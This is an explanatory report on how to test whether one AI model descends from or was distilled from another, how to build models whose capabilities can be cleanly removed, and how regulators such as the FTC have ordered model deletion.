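
$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\0&-3\end{pmatrix} \qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}-3&0\\1&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

Their similarity is about 0.95, almost entirely because both have −3 along the diagonal. After the subtraction, each has a single 1 in a different place, and their similarity is 0. The effect was smaller in real models, where the average similarity between independent models fell from 0.027 to 0.0015.

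Thakur and Khoury tested the method on small language models whose history they knew:

| Relation to the original model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Compressed to fewer bits per weight | 0.999 |
| Merged with an adapter | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| Pruned (30–70% of weights removed) | 0.937 |
| Distilled into new weights | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

The lowest score among the 21 descendants was 0.855, and the highest among the 24 other comparisons was 0.004. The method also worked on public models. Two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B scored above 0.99 against the original, and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven independent models with the same design all scored below 0.001.

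This test would probably link A to B and C, but not to D if D had started from its own random weights. Distilled models correctly score low because they inherit no weights, so a developer accused of distillation can't use a low score to clear itself.

A high score can also mislead. If the buyer and the acquired firm had both built on the same open model, their models would score as related even if neither company had used the other's work. The score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which company copied the other. The method also works only when the two models have the same number of layers and the same width.

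With seven independent models for comparison, the method's statistical guarantee is only that an unrelated model would score highest at most one time in eight. The huge gap between the scores is much stronger evidence than that guarantee, but a court that wanted a precise error rate would need many more independent models, which may not exist for a rare design.

### Testing a model through its answers

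Often the investigator can't get the suspect model's weights and can only send it questions. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this situation, based on language models remembering recent training examples better than earlier ones. The original model's owner takes a sample of that model's training examples, estimates the probability that the suspect model gives to each, and checks whether examples from later in training tend to have higher probabilities. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model could show this pattern only by chance.

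Even when the suspect is an exact copy, the correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a large sample. With $n$ examples, chance typically produces a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 examples that is 0.01, so a real correlation of 0.01 would be indistinguishable from chance. With a million examples it is 0.001, so the same correlation would be ten times the typical chance value.

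Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. For all but six, an unrelated model would have had about a one in 100 million chance or less of producing such a strong result. Three of the weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. The test also exposed a mistake in the documentation of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model. Its developers had reportedly removed duplicates from its training data, but what the model had memorized matched the training order of the version with duplicates.

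To use the test, the owner needs a log of the original training order. The test identifies a particular training run, not a dataset, so if a buyer trained a new model on the firm's data in a different random order, the test would classify that model as independent.

Sometimes the owner has only text that the suspect model wrote, such as posts on a website. The owner can then repeat the last part of its own model's training several times, reshuffling the data each time, and check whether the text fits the original model unusually well compared with the retrained versions. In tests with tiny models, 320 tokens were enough to identify an exact copy. But the test could no longer reliably identify the copy after it had been fine-tuned on a number of documents equal to 1% of the original training data.

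Another approach is to look for unusual mistakes that two models share. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps 40 that the original model answers wrongly but confidently, whatever the order of the options, and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. A model's descendants largely keep its answers, including the wrong ones. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so for 10. With random questions the gap was much smaller, 32 against 21.

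In a trial on 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. It needs no training log and takes less than a minute to run on a suspect model. But Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade the test. Most of the test's questions come from a public set, so a developer could train its model to answer them differently.

### Why distilled students are hard to recognise

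Distillation doesn't copy weights, so one possible test is to look for similar answers instead. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", and lists the 20 most likely next tokens for each. It measures the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of tokens they share by the number of distinct tokens across both. Two lists of 20 with 10 tokens in common have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

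Models with no known relationship had an average overlap of 0.22, and fine-tuned models had an overlap of 0.39 with their base. But models trained separately on identical data, with no shared weights, reached 0.48. A high overlap could therefore mean that one model came from the other or that both developers had used much of the same public data.

The method was better at narrowing a search than at identifying a single source. For each of five models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the model that supplied the starting weights was among the two closest of 33 candidates, but it was the closest in only one case.

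Finding the teacher was harder. Wu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher and compared its most likely first tokens with those of 13 models. The four distilled students among them agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 77–85% of the prompts, but two ordinary Qwen3 models agreed on 86%. The test did not separate the students as a group. If the 13 models were relabelled at random, a difference at least as large as the one between students and non-students would appear about 13% of the time (p = 0.13).

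Distillation seemed to leave some trace. The student built on Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the teacher on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B model. But an investigator usually doesn't have such a close comparison model, and without one, 79% would look unremarkable. The test also included only 13 models, so it could have missed a real difference.

### Marks planted in advance

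A company that expects others to distil its model can strengthen the evidence by marking the model's answers. At each step, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green", and the company biases the model slightly towards green tokens. A student trained on enough of this text also produces green tokens more often, whereas about half the tokens from a model not trained on it are green.

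The original version of this method makes all green tokens more likely by the same amount, including ones that make little sense. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a third model as a stand-in for the unknown student, to find the changes that a student is most likely to learn. They adjust each token's score in proportion to

$$q\,(g - G)$$

where $q$ is the probability the stand-in gives the token, $g$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and $G$ is the total probability of all green tokens.

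Suppose a debugging agent's next token could be "edit" (70%), "search" (20%) or "stop" (10%), and only the last two are green. Then $G$ is 0.3, and the adjustments are −0.21, +0.14 and +0.07. "Search" gets twice the boost of "stop" because it is twice as likely, and a green token with a probability near zero gets almost no boost.

To test a suspect, the owner counts how often it chooses green tokens. If it does so in 52% of 10,000 different contexts, the probability of a result that high without the mark is at most

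$$e^{-2 \times 10{,}000 \times (0.52 - 0.5)^2} \approx 0.0003$$

In the most realistic setting, the student came from a different model family than the stand-in, and the owner saw only the student's answers. The new method detected 55% of the students with no false alarms in 100 trials, compared with 24% for the original. With either method, a mark this strong left the teacher solving only about two-thirds of grade-school math problems, compared with about 80% with a weaker mark. A company could mark only the answers it gives to suspicious accounts, but the evidence weakens if much of the student's training data is unmarked.

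te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put the mark in the weights instead, so that it would still work if someone stole the model. They use mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They train three secretly chosen experts to prefer green tokens. To check a text, the owner runs it through its own copy of the model to find where those experts would have been active, then counts the green tokens that follow. In texts of about 300 tokens, this detected 92.5% of marked ones on average, with a target of 1% false alarms. The mark reduced accuracy on standard tests by only 0.4 percentage points.

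The mark also passed to a student with a different design. te Lintelo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a dense model with no separate experts, on 40,000 texts from a marked teacher. They did this with two teachers and detected the mark in 79.2% and 81.1% of the students' texts. For students of unmarked teachers, the false-alarm rates were 1.4% and 1.3%. These are rates for single texts, so an investigator with dozens of texts from one student could be much more certain. But when another model paraphrased texts from the marked models themselves, detection fell to between 35% and 57%.

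A mark could also help a court check whether a developer has obeyed an order to retrain a model without a teacher's answers. If the mark were still there, that would be evidence that the developer had not complied. Its absence would prove less, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a mark while leaving the skill in place. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, te Lintelo and colleagues detected the mark in only 60–66% of the marked models' texts.

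### How many matches would be false

The main results measure different things, so they are not a ranking:

| Test | What it needs | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual signatures | Both models' weights | All 21 descendants | None in 24 comparisons |
| Training order | The original's training log and the suspect's answers | All but six of over 40 models, at p of about 10⁻⁸ or less | Set by the chosen threshold |
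| Stemma | The original model and the suspect's answers | 87.8% of related pairs | 1% |
| Antidistillation fingerprinting | Marked answers and the suspect's answers | 55% of students | None in 100 trials |
| Marked experts | A marked teacher and the student's text | 79–81% of texts | 1.3–1.4% |

Even a test with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly wrong matches if few of the models tested are true descendants. Suppose an investigator tests 100 models, 5 of which descend from the acquired firm's. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the investigator should expect about 4.5 true matches and 0.95 false ones (1% of the other 95), so roughly one match in six would be wrong.

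The same test would be nearly useless for searching a large public collection. If 50 of 100,000 models were true descendants, the test would flag about 45 of them, along with about 1,000 unrelated models.

A second test can remove many of the false matches, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two tests that rely on similar answers might both wrongly match a pair of models trained on the same data, so weights or training records would be a better second check. False alarms may also be more common in a real dispute than in a benchmark, because a rival's model is more likely than a random one to have the same open base model or similar training data. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma's scores as the sole basis for enforcement. Thakur and Khoury give a similar warning about their own method, as do Wu and colleagues about theirs.

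### How much the descendant inherited

Even a correct match doesn't show how much of a capability came from the original. CodeLlama's score of 0.336 measures how closely its weights still match LLaMA 2's after long additional training, so it doesn't mean that LLaMA 2 supplied a third of its coding ability. The score would be the same whether that training had improved CodeLlama's coding ability or ruined it. A distilled student can score almost zero and still have learned most of what it can do from its teacher.

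The p-values from these tests don't measure how much of a capability a model inherited. Testing a suspect model on ten times as many examples will usually give a far smaller p-value, even though the model hasn't changed. A student model could also pick up a watermark from watermarked answers about cooking but get its debugging skill from another source.

A court may need to know how much a disputed model or dataset contributed, as well as whether it was used, for example to decide how much of a product's value came from unlawful data. Measuring that contribution still requires retraining the model without the disputed material and comparing the retrained model with the original. Lineage evidence can help identify which material to leave out.

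## Can models be built so that a capability comes out cleanly?

A developer can avoid much of this retraining by deciding, before training, which weights will store a particular kind of knowledge. Deleting those weights later should remove the knowledge and leave the rest of the model working. In experiments with fairly small models, this method has worked about as well as leaving the material out of the training data, and better when many examples had no label. It works much less well on a model already trained in the ordinary way.

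Ordinary training spreads what a model learns across many weights, so there is no separate part to delete. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) therefore leave the model unchanged and add small gates that turn down certain signals when a question touches the unwanted topic. On questions designed to draw the knowledge out, the gated model's recall score was 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the best alternative. The team concludes that the knowledge is gone, but it is only suppressed, because anyone with the model's files can remove the gates.

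Adapters and separately trained shards keep knowledge in a known place, but an adapter may be too small to hold everything a model learns in pre-training, and sharding can make the whole system less accurate. The methods below are meant to keep knowledge in a known part of a single model.

### Reserving weights for a subject

For each training example, the algorithm calculates a gradient, which tells it how to change every weight. In 2024, Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which lets an example change only the weights that the developer has chosen for its subject. In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) published an improved version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. To make biology removable from a model, they did the following:

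1. **Reserve some weights.** Each block of the model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network with thousands of units. They set aside one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in every block for biology.
2. **Sort the training text.** One group contains text labelled as biology, another contains text that is confidently about something else, and a third contains everything without a confident label.
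3. **Train on the biology text.** The model uses all its weights to make predictions. The algorithm calculates the gradient as usual, then sets it to zero for every weight outside the reserved part, so only the reserved weights change.
4. **Train on the text about other things.** The algorithm temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
5. **Train on the unlabelled text.** All the weights take part and can change.
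6. **Delete.** After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

In practice, the algorithm mixes the three kinds of text throughout training.

The original gradient routing blocked the signal earlier, while it was still travelling back through the network. This distorted the gradients of the weights that were supposed to learn and let biology text change some weights outside the reserved part. In the biology test, a model trained that way ended up roughly where a model trained without the biology articles had been after 20% of its training.

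### The biology test

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They labelled the articles using Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

They converted each result into computing power. In this table, 60 would mean that a model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute:

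| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking, after deletion | 1 | 62 | 95 |
| Leaving out biology | about 5 | 93 | 110 |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | about 4 | 33 | 115 |

Masking removed slightly more biology than either kind of filtering, probably in part because articles on medicine or the environment also contain biology. Leaving out only the biology articles keeps that material in, and leaving out the related articles too loses a lot of medicine and chemistry.

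The masked model had about as much general knowledge as an ordinary model trained with 5–6% less compute. The filtered models had more general knowledge than an ordinary model because they were trained on fewer subjects with the same compute.

The removal also held up well in a relearning test. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture that was half biology. The masked model needed 92 million biology tokens to become as good at biology as the unfiltered model, the same number as a model trained without biology and related subjects. A model trained without biology but with the related subjects needed 85 million, and a model that learned biology normally and then unlearned it with RMU needed only 13 million.

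Part of this resistance could have come from the masked model being slightly worse at everything. To check, the researchers repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. The masked model still took about as long to recover its biology knowledge as the model trained without biology, but it regained some of it faster at the start. A small part of what it had learned was therefore probably still in the remaining weights.

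### Missing labels

Filtering fails when the developer doesn't recognise the material. To measure how much masking helps, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. When 20% was unlabelled, a 64-million-parameter model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking, all of which a filter using the same labels would have missed. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many.

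This seems to happen because once the reserved weights have learned some Spanish, they also pick up most of what the model learns from the unlabelled Spanish. Researchers call this absorption. A toy model shows how it can happen. Suppose a skill can reach the output by two paths, one reserved and one ordinary. Each path multiplies two weights, all four weights start at 0.1, and the output is the sum of the two products. The training target is an output of 1.

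Labelled examples first train only the reserved path, until both its weights are 0.9 and it contributes 0.81 to the output. Unlabelled examples then train both paths. Each weight changes in proportion to the other weight on its path, so the reserved path's weights, which are nine times as large as the ordinary path's, also change nine times as much. When the output reaches 1, the reserved path supplies about 0.988 and the ordinary path 0.012, so deleting the reserved path leaves only 0.012. If no examples had been labelled, each path would have supplied 0.5, and deleting one would have left half the skill.

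Absorption could help a buyer that has lost track of some of an acquired firm's material, such as debugging logs pasted into an internal manual. But absorption is based on resemblance rather than source, so the reserved weights might also absorb what the model learns from the buyer's own debugging logs. Deleting those weights would then remove some of the buyer's own skill. The buyer could reduce this loss by labelling its own logs as material to keep, so that the algorithm turns off the reserved weights when training on them.

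The model was also weak at biology before anything was deleted. With the settings used in the biology test and the reserved weights still in place, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. More reserved units and looser masking raised this to 70%, but deletion then left biology at 12% instead of 1%. A company that pays for an acquired firm's data wants to use it, so it would probably choose the looser settings and accept that more of the capability would remain after deletion.

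### Separate modules for several subjects

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied gradient routing to larger models and several subjects at once. They added a small module for each subject to every block of the model. When the model trains on virology text, for example, it uses its core and the virology module. Training on that text always updates the module and, in the main experiment, updates the core half the time. The developer can later switch off or delete any module.

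They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp, which is rare in ordinary training data, stood in for a company's private code, so this is one of the closest tests to the case of an acquired asset. With a module off, the model did about as badly on that module's subject as a model trained without that text, and it resisted brief fine-tuning about as well. Producing the same five combinations of subjects by filtering the training text took five full training runs instead of one.

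The core learned from about half of the labelled virology batches, so it differs from a core that never saw any virology. Deleting a module may therefore not fully meet the removal standard, even though the scores are similar.

When half of the training data had no labels, the modules did much better than filtering. With the modules off, the model predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. With filtering, or with adapters added to a filtered model, the figure was 85%. (Even 60% may overstate what was left, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English.)

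With complete labels, though, adapters did about as well as modules. A buyer that knows exactly which files came from the acquired firm can therefore keep the firm's contribution in an adapter without special pre-training, if an adapter is large enough to learn it. Modules did better when the model had to use several subjects at once, because adapters usually performed worse when added together.

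### Moving knowledge that a model already has

All of this requires training the model from scratch. Many large models already have parts that look removable, the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Experts are small feed-forward networks. In each block, a router scores them for every token, and only the few with the highest scores, for example 8 out of 256, process it. The block then adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores. This lets a developer build a very large model that takes fairly little compute to run.

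In an ordinary model of this kind, however, there is usually no virology expert to delete. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) report in *EMO* that experts tend to specialise in patterns such as prepositions or punctuation. They got experts to group by subject by making all the tokens in a document choose from the same limited pool. In their 14-billion-parameter model, keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered accuracy on it by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 in an ordinary model. This shows that the chosen experts can work without the others, but removing a subject would require that the others can't do it, which the result doesn't show.

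In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues describe a way to move a trained model's existing knowledge into new experts. They tested it on three models, using hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The method first adds eight experts to every block by copying those that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does, and weakens the originals. Training then continues on both kinds of text. Both can change the router, but hazardous text can otherwise change only the new experts, and ordinary text only the original ones. The new experts are turned off while the model processes ordinary text. An added penalty trains the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and ordinary text elsewhere. Finally, the developer removes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to clean up what is left.

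Jin and colleagues measured the result with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark on which guessing scores about 25%. Even a score that low would not prove that the capability had been removed, and they had no retrained reference model to compare with.

Gradient masking alone left most of the biology knowledge in Intern-S2. It lowered the model's biology score from 83.4% to 68.4%, about a quarter of the way to guessing. Masking controls where new knowledge goes, but the original experts had already learned the biology in pre-training. Turning off the new experts for ordinary text and training the router lowered the score to 64.3%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts instead lowered it only to 78.9%, so the method had moved some biology into the new experts. But even at 64.3%, about two-thirds of the original score above guessing remained.

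RMU removed most of the rest, at least until further training. These are the biology scores for two of the models, in per cent:

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| New experts cut out | 62.9 | 64.3 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| New experts cut out, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 |
| New experts cut out, then RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 |
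| As above, but with the new experts put back for fine-tuning and then cut out again | 42.8 | 55.0 |

The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without the life-science material. It almost completely undid RMU when RMU was used alone. Moving the knowledge first clearly helped, but the best results in the last row depend on putting the hazardous experts back during fine-tuning, so that they absorb any biology the model learns.

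A company that wants to sell a safe version of its own model can do this because it keeps the full version for authorised users. A buyer ordered to give up an acquired capability could not, because it would have to keep the part it was supposed to surrender. The figures of 63.0% and 64.6% are more relevant to that buyer, and they are about the same as those after cutting out the experts without any clean-up.

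The experts are also easy to put back, and restoring them raised Qwen3.5's biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%. An order would therefore have to cover every saved copy of the experts as well as the model in use.

The removal also lowered general-knowledge scores. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5's score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the loss, though they make up only 15% of the questions.

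### Experts that belong to different owners

Keeping each owner's data in a separate expert from the start gives a much stronger result. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each owner starts with the same public model and adds an expert, which begins as a copy of that model's feed-forward networks. The owner trains the expert on its own data and also trains a row of numbers that the router uses to decide when to call the expert. Everything else stays fixed. An operator then combines all the experts and rows in one model.

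When an owner withdraws, the operator deletes that owner's expert and row. No owner has changed the shared weights, so nothing trained on the withdrawn data remains. This fully meets the removal standard for the model's weights, as removing an unmerged adapter does. The owner still has the data, the expert and access to the public model, and so keeps something that works. By contrast, a module from inside a buyer's private model would be of little use to the firm that supplied the data.

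Shi and colleagues tested this with seven datasets that stood in for private ones, including news, maths, code and Reddit posts. The full model, with 37 billion parameters, averaged 52.4 across the tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but did about as well as before on other tasks. However, the full model scored only slightly higher on news than the public model, 80.7 compared with 76.0. In maths it scored 48.5 compared with 8.2, so removing the maths expert would probably lower the maths score much more.

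An optional tuning step weakens the guarantee. After assembling the model, the operator can tune the whole router on public text that resembles each owner's data. This changes the rows for all the experts together, so if an owner leaves, the remaining rows could still reflect that owner. To keep the full guarantee, the operator would have to repeat the tuning without that owner or skip it altogether. Skipping it lowered the average score to 51.3 in the test.

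Sharing an expert can also reveal something about its training data. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 maths documents and counted how many the models could complete almost word for word. The rate was 0.1% for the public model, 1.6% after further training on maths alone, and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its maths expert. *MetaMoE* (2026) points to another leak. An expert's row in the router starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, so it may show roughly what they are about. Withdrawing an expert stops the operator from using it in future, but can't retrieve data already extracted or copies already downloaded.

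A later version of the idea no longer keeps the shared weights fixed. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) wanted to add experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. They found that fixing the shared weights made the experts much worse, probably because following instructions and using tools require changes throughout the model. They therefore let the later stages of each expert's training change some or all of the shared weights, then averaged the different versions when they combined the experts.

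Deleting an expert would then leave part of its influence behind. Suppose the maths expert's training raises a shared weight by 0.4 and the training of the other three experts doesn't change it. The average rises by 0.1 and stays there after the operator deletes the maths expert. The operator could fix this by saving each expert's version of the shared weights, averaging them again without the maths version, and retraining the router. This would take fairly little compute, because the router needs only 5% of the fine-tuning data.

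Morrison and colleagues added experts one at a time but didn't remove any in their main tests. Adding the safety expert last raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and changed each of the other scores by less than two points. Removing that expert completely should return the model to about where it was before, so the other owners would lose very little.

### Deciding in advance what may have to go

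Reserved weights, modules and owners' experts all require the developer to know, before training, what somebody might later want removed. A company that has just bought another knows which files came with the deal, so until the review is over, it could train an expert or adapter on those files alone. But a developer that learns years later that it trained on another company's stolen outputs has no module to delete. It could try to move the knowledge afterwards, but Jin and colleagues got much weaker results that way.

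Modules don't solve the problem of entangled skills either. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible with any method if the unwanted capability overlaps heavily with one the developer wants to keep.

It is also uncertain how well these methods would work in the largest models. Shilov and colleagues found that less Spanish leaked into the ordinary weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Roland and colleagues found that modules worked about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, though they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. These trends are encouraging, but the largest models are many times bigger and also go through long fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive this further training. Morrison and colleagues' difficulty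 with fixed shared weights suggests that this could be a serious problem.

Even if an acquired firm's knowledge sits entirely in one removable expert, it can still spread through the model's outputs. If the buyer distils the whole model with that expert included, the student can learn the knowledge in its ordinary weights. The original model's shared weights can learn it the same way if the buyer trains them on the model's answers. To prevent this, the buyer would have to switch off the expert whenever the model generates training data, or label everything the whole model writes and train only the removable part on it.

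## What do regulators order when a model cannot be separated from its data?

Removable modules help only a developer that expected to need them. Regulators mostly deal with companies that didn't, and several regulators have ordered a company to destroy the whole model, a remedy lawyers call model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. Deletion is blunter than extraction, but it doesn't require anyone to find the disputed data's contribution in the weights. It also destroys whatever the model learned lawfully, and the people whose data the company took get nothing back directly.

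### From Cambridge Analytica to Everalbum

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica. The company had harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook users and trained algorithms on it to target advertisements, according to Wilf-Townsend's law review article *The Deletion Remedy* (2025).

The FTC's *Final Order* (2019) told the company to destroy the data along with "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from it. The order took effect 60 days after the FTC served it. The company then had 10 days to destroy everything and 30 days to confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it.

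Cambridge Analytica was defunct by then and never answered the FTC's complaint, according to the security company Sophos. The case therefore established the wording of the remedy without testing it on a working business. The FTC also required Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app that collected the data, and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

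Everalbum, which was still trading, had run a photo-storage app called Ever and trained face-recognition software on its users' photos. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about their control over this use of their photos and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate. Within 90 days, it also had to delete face embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe a face, unless the user had expressly consented to them. The same deadline applied to every model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users, but the company had to delete those models even if the users had consented.

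Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a separate sworn statement. The FTC could also demand records with ten days' notice, interview employees and pose as a customer, but the order did not require an outside expert to examine the company's models.

A year later the company, by then renamed Paravision, filed a compliance report. Paravision wrote one sentence about the deletions, saying that it had submitted the required statements on time. It also said that the face-recognition technology it was now selling had been trained only on public datasets, images of employees who had agreed, and purchased images whose sellers had to obtain consent. It said the technology ranked among the best in the world.

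Everalbum had lost its models but could still recognise faces. That can meet the removal standard, which covers only what the disputed photos contributed, but it depends on how the company built the new models. If it had used an old model to label the new photos, the replacement could have learned some of what the old model had learned from Ever's users, as in distillation. Nothing suggests that Paravision did this, but a statement about where the training images came from does not rule it out. The Cambridge Analytica wording would have covered such a replacement more clearly, because it applied to any work product that originated partly in the data.

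### Later orders and a change of course

The FTC used similar wording against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 and the education company Edmodo in 2023, both over children's data. Its 2023 order against the camera maker Ring made an exception for any deletion that was "technically infeasible". In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using a face-recognition system that wrongly identified customers as criminals. A February 2024 order required Rite Aid to delete the photos, the videos and any models derived from them, and to tell third parties that had received the data to do the same. The FTC then issued orders against the antivirus company Avast and several sellers of location data, the last in January 2025.

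The agency did not go this far with Amazon, which it accused in 2023 of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant. It barred Amazon from training on deleted recordings but let the company keep the models it had already trained.

Nearly all of these cases ended in settlements, so the FTC did not have to defend the remedy in court. Wilf-Townsend traces the remedy's legal basis to the agency's general power to seek injunctions. That power became more important in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use it to make companies give up past profits. Kaminski's Jotwell review *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls* (2025) suggests that some commissioners may have been developing a replacement for the tools they were losing.

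By 2026, the FTC seemed to be abandoning model deletion. On 30 March it proposed a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given photos and demographic data to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, against its privacy policy. Clarifai used them to train face-recognition models. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and its owner from misrepresenting their privacy practices. It does not require anyone to delete data or models, and Clarifai was not a party to it. The law firm Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the order also lacks the continuing compliance programme found in many earlier privacy orders.

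On the same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). The agency had already withdrawn a 2024 order against the AI writing company Rytr because the order burdened innovation (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). But it still requires some data deletion, and in June it ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary records after a breach (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026).

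Clarifai deleted the material anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted 3 million photos. Nine days later it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a critic of the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them, so the public knows less about this deletion than about Everalbum's. Clarifai's deletion also came about 12 years after the transfer, by which time the company had probably gained most of the benefit.

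### Europe, South Korea and copyright

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took a more gradual approach in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A regulator can fine a developer, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawful part of a dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. The regulator can consider whether the developer could correct the problem in another way, such as by retraining the model.

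The opinion also provides that if a developer makes an unlawfully trained model anonymous, and using it no longer involves personal data, the earlier violation should not affect the model's later use. To count as anonymous, the model must carry only an insignificant chance that someone could get personal data out of it, deliberately or by accident. Unlike the FTC's orders, which depended on how a company had trained its model, this test depends on what the model still contains. The test would do little to help a firm that wanted its debugging methods back, since a model can keep a skill without keeping anyone's personal data.

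In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model built with data from the payment app Kakao Pay. Kakao Pay had sent Alipay data on about 40 million users without proper consent, and Alipay used it to build a model that scored how likely customers were to have too little money for their Apple purchases. The regulator also fined Kakao Pay and Apple. Like OkCupid, Kakao Pay had passed the data to another company, but here the regulator's order applied to the company that had built the model.

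In copyright cases, US judges may order the destruction of unlawful copies and of "articles by means of which" somebody could make more. The New York Times has asked for such an order against OpenAI, which would include destroying GPT models trained on its journalism. The statute doesn't require the judge to grant one. The judge has to consider whether the harm is irreparable, whether money would be enough, how much each side would suffer, and the public interest.

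The largest copyright settlement with an AI company required Anthropic to destroy pirated book files, but not any models. In June 2025 a federal judge had ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The remaining claim therefore concerned how Anthropic had obtained and stored the books, not what its models had learned from them. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

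A model is more vulnerable if a court regards its weights as a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised, while the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training photographs because it did not store them. The rulings don't necessarily conflict, because the cases involved different laws and different evidence of memorisation.

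### Whether deletion goes too far

Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that the FTC's formula amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, which requires a company to destroy a model if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. By one report, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of that. If training on those works, or even on a single 500-word blog post, had been unlawful, the formula would require OpenAI to destroy the whole model, even though it could write code and translate almost as well without that data.

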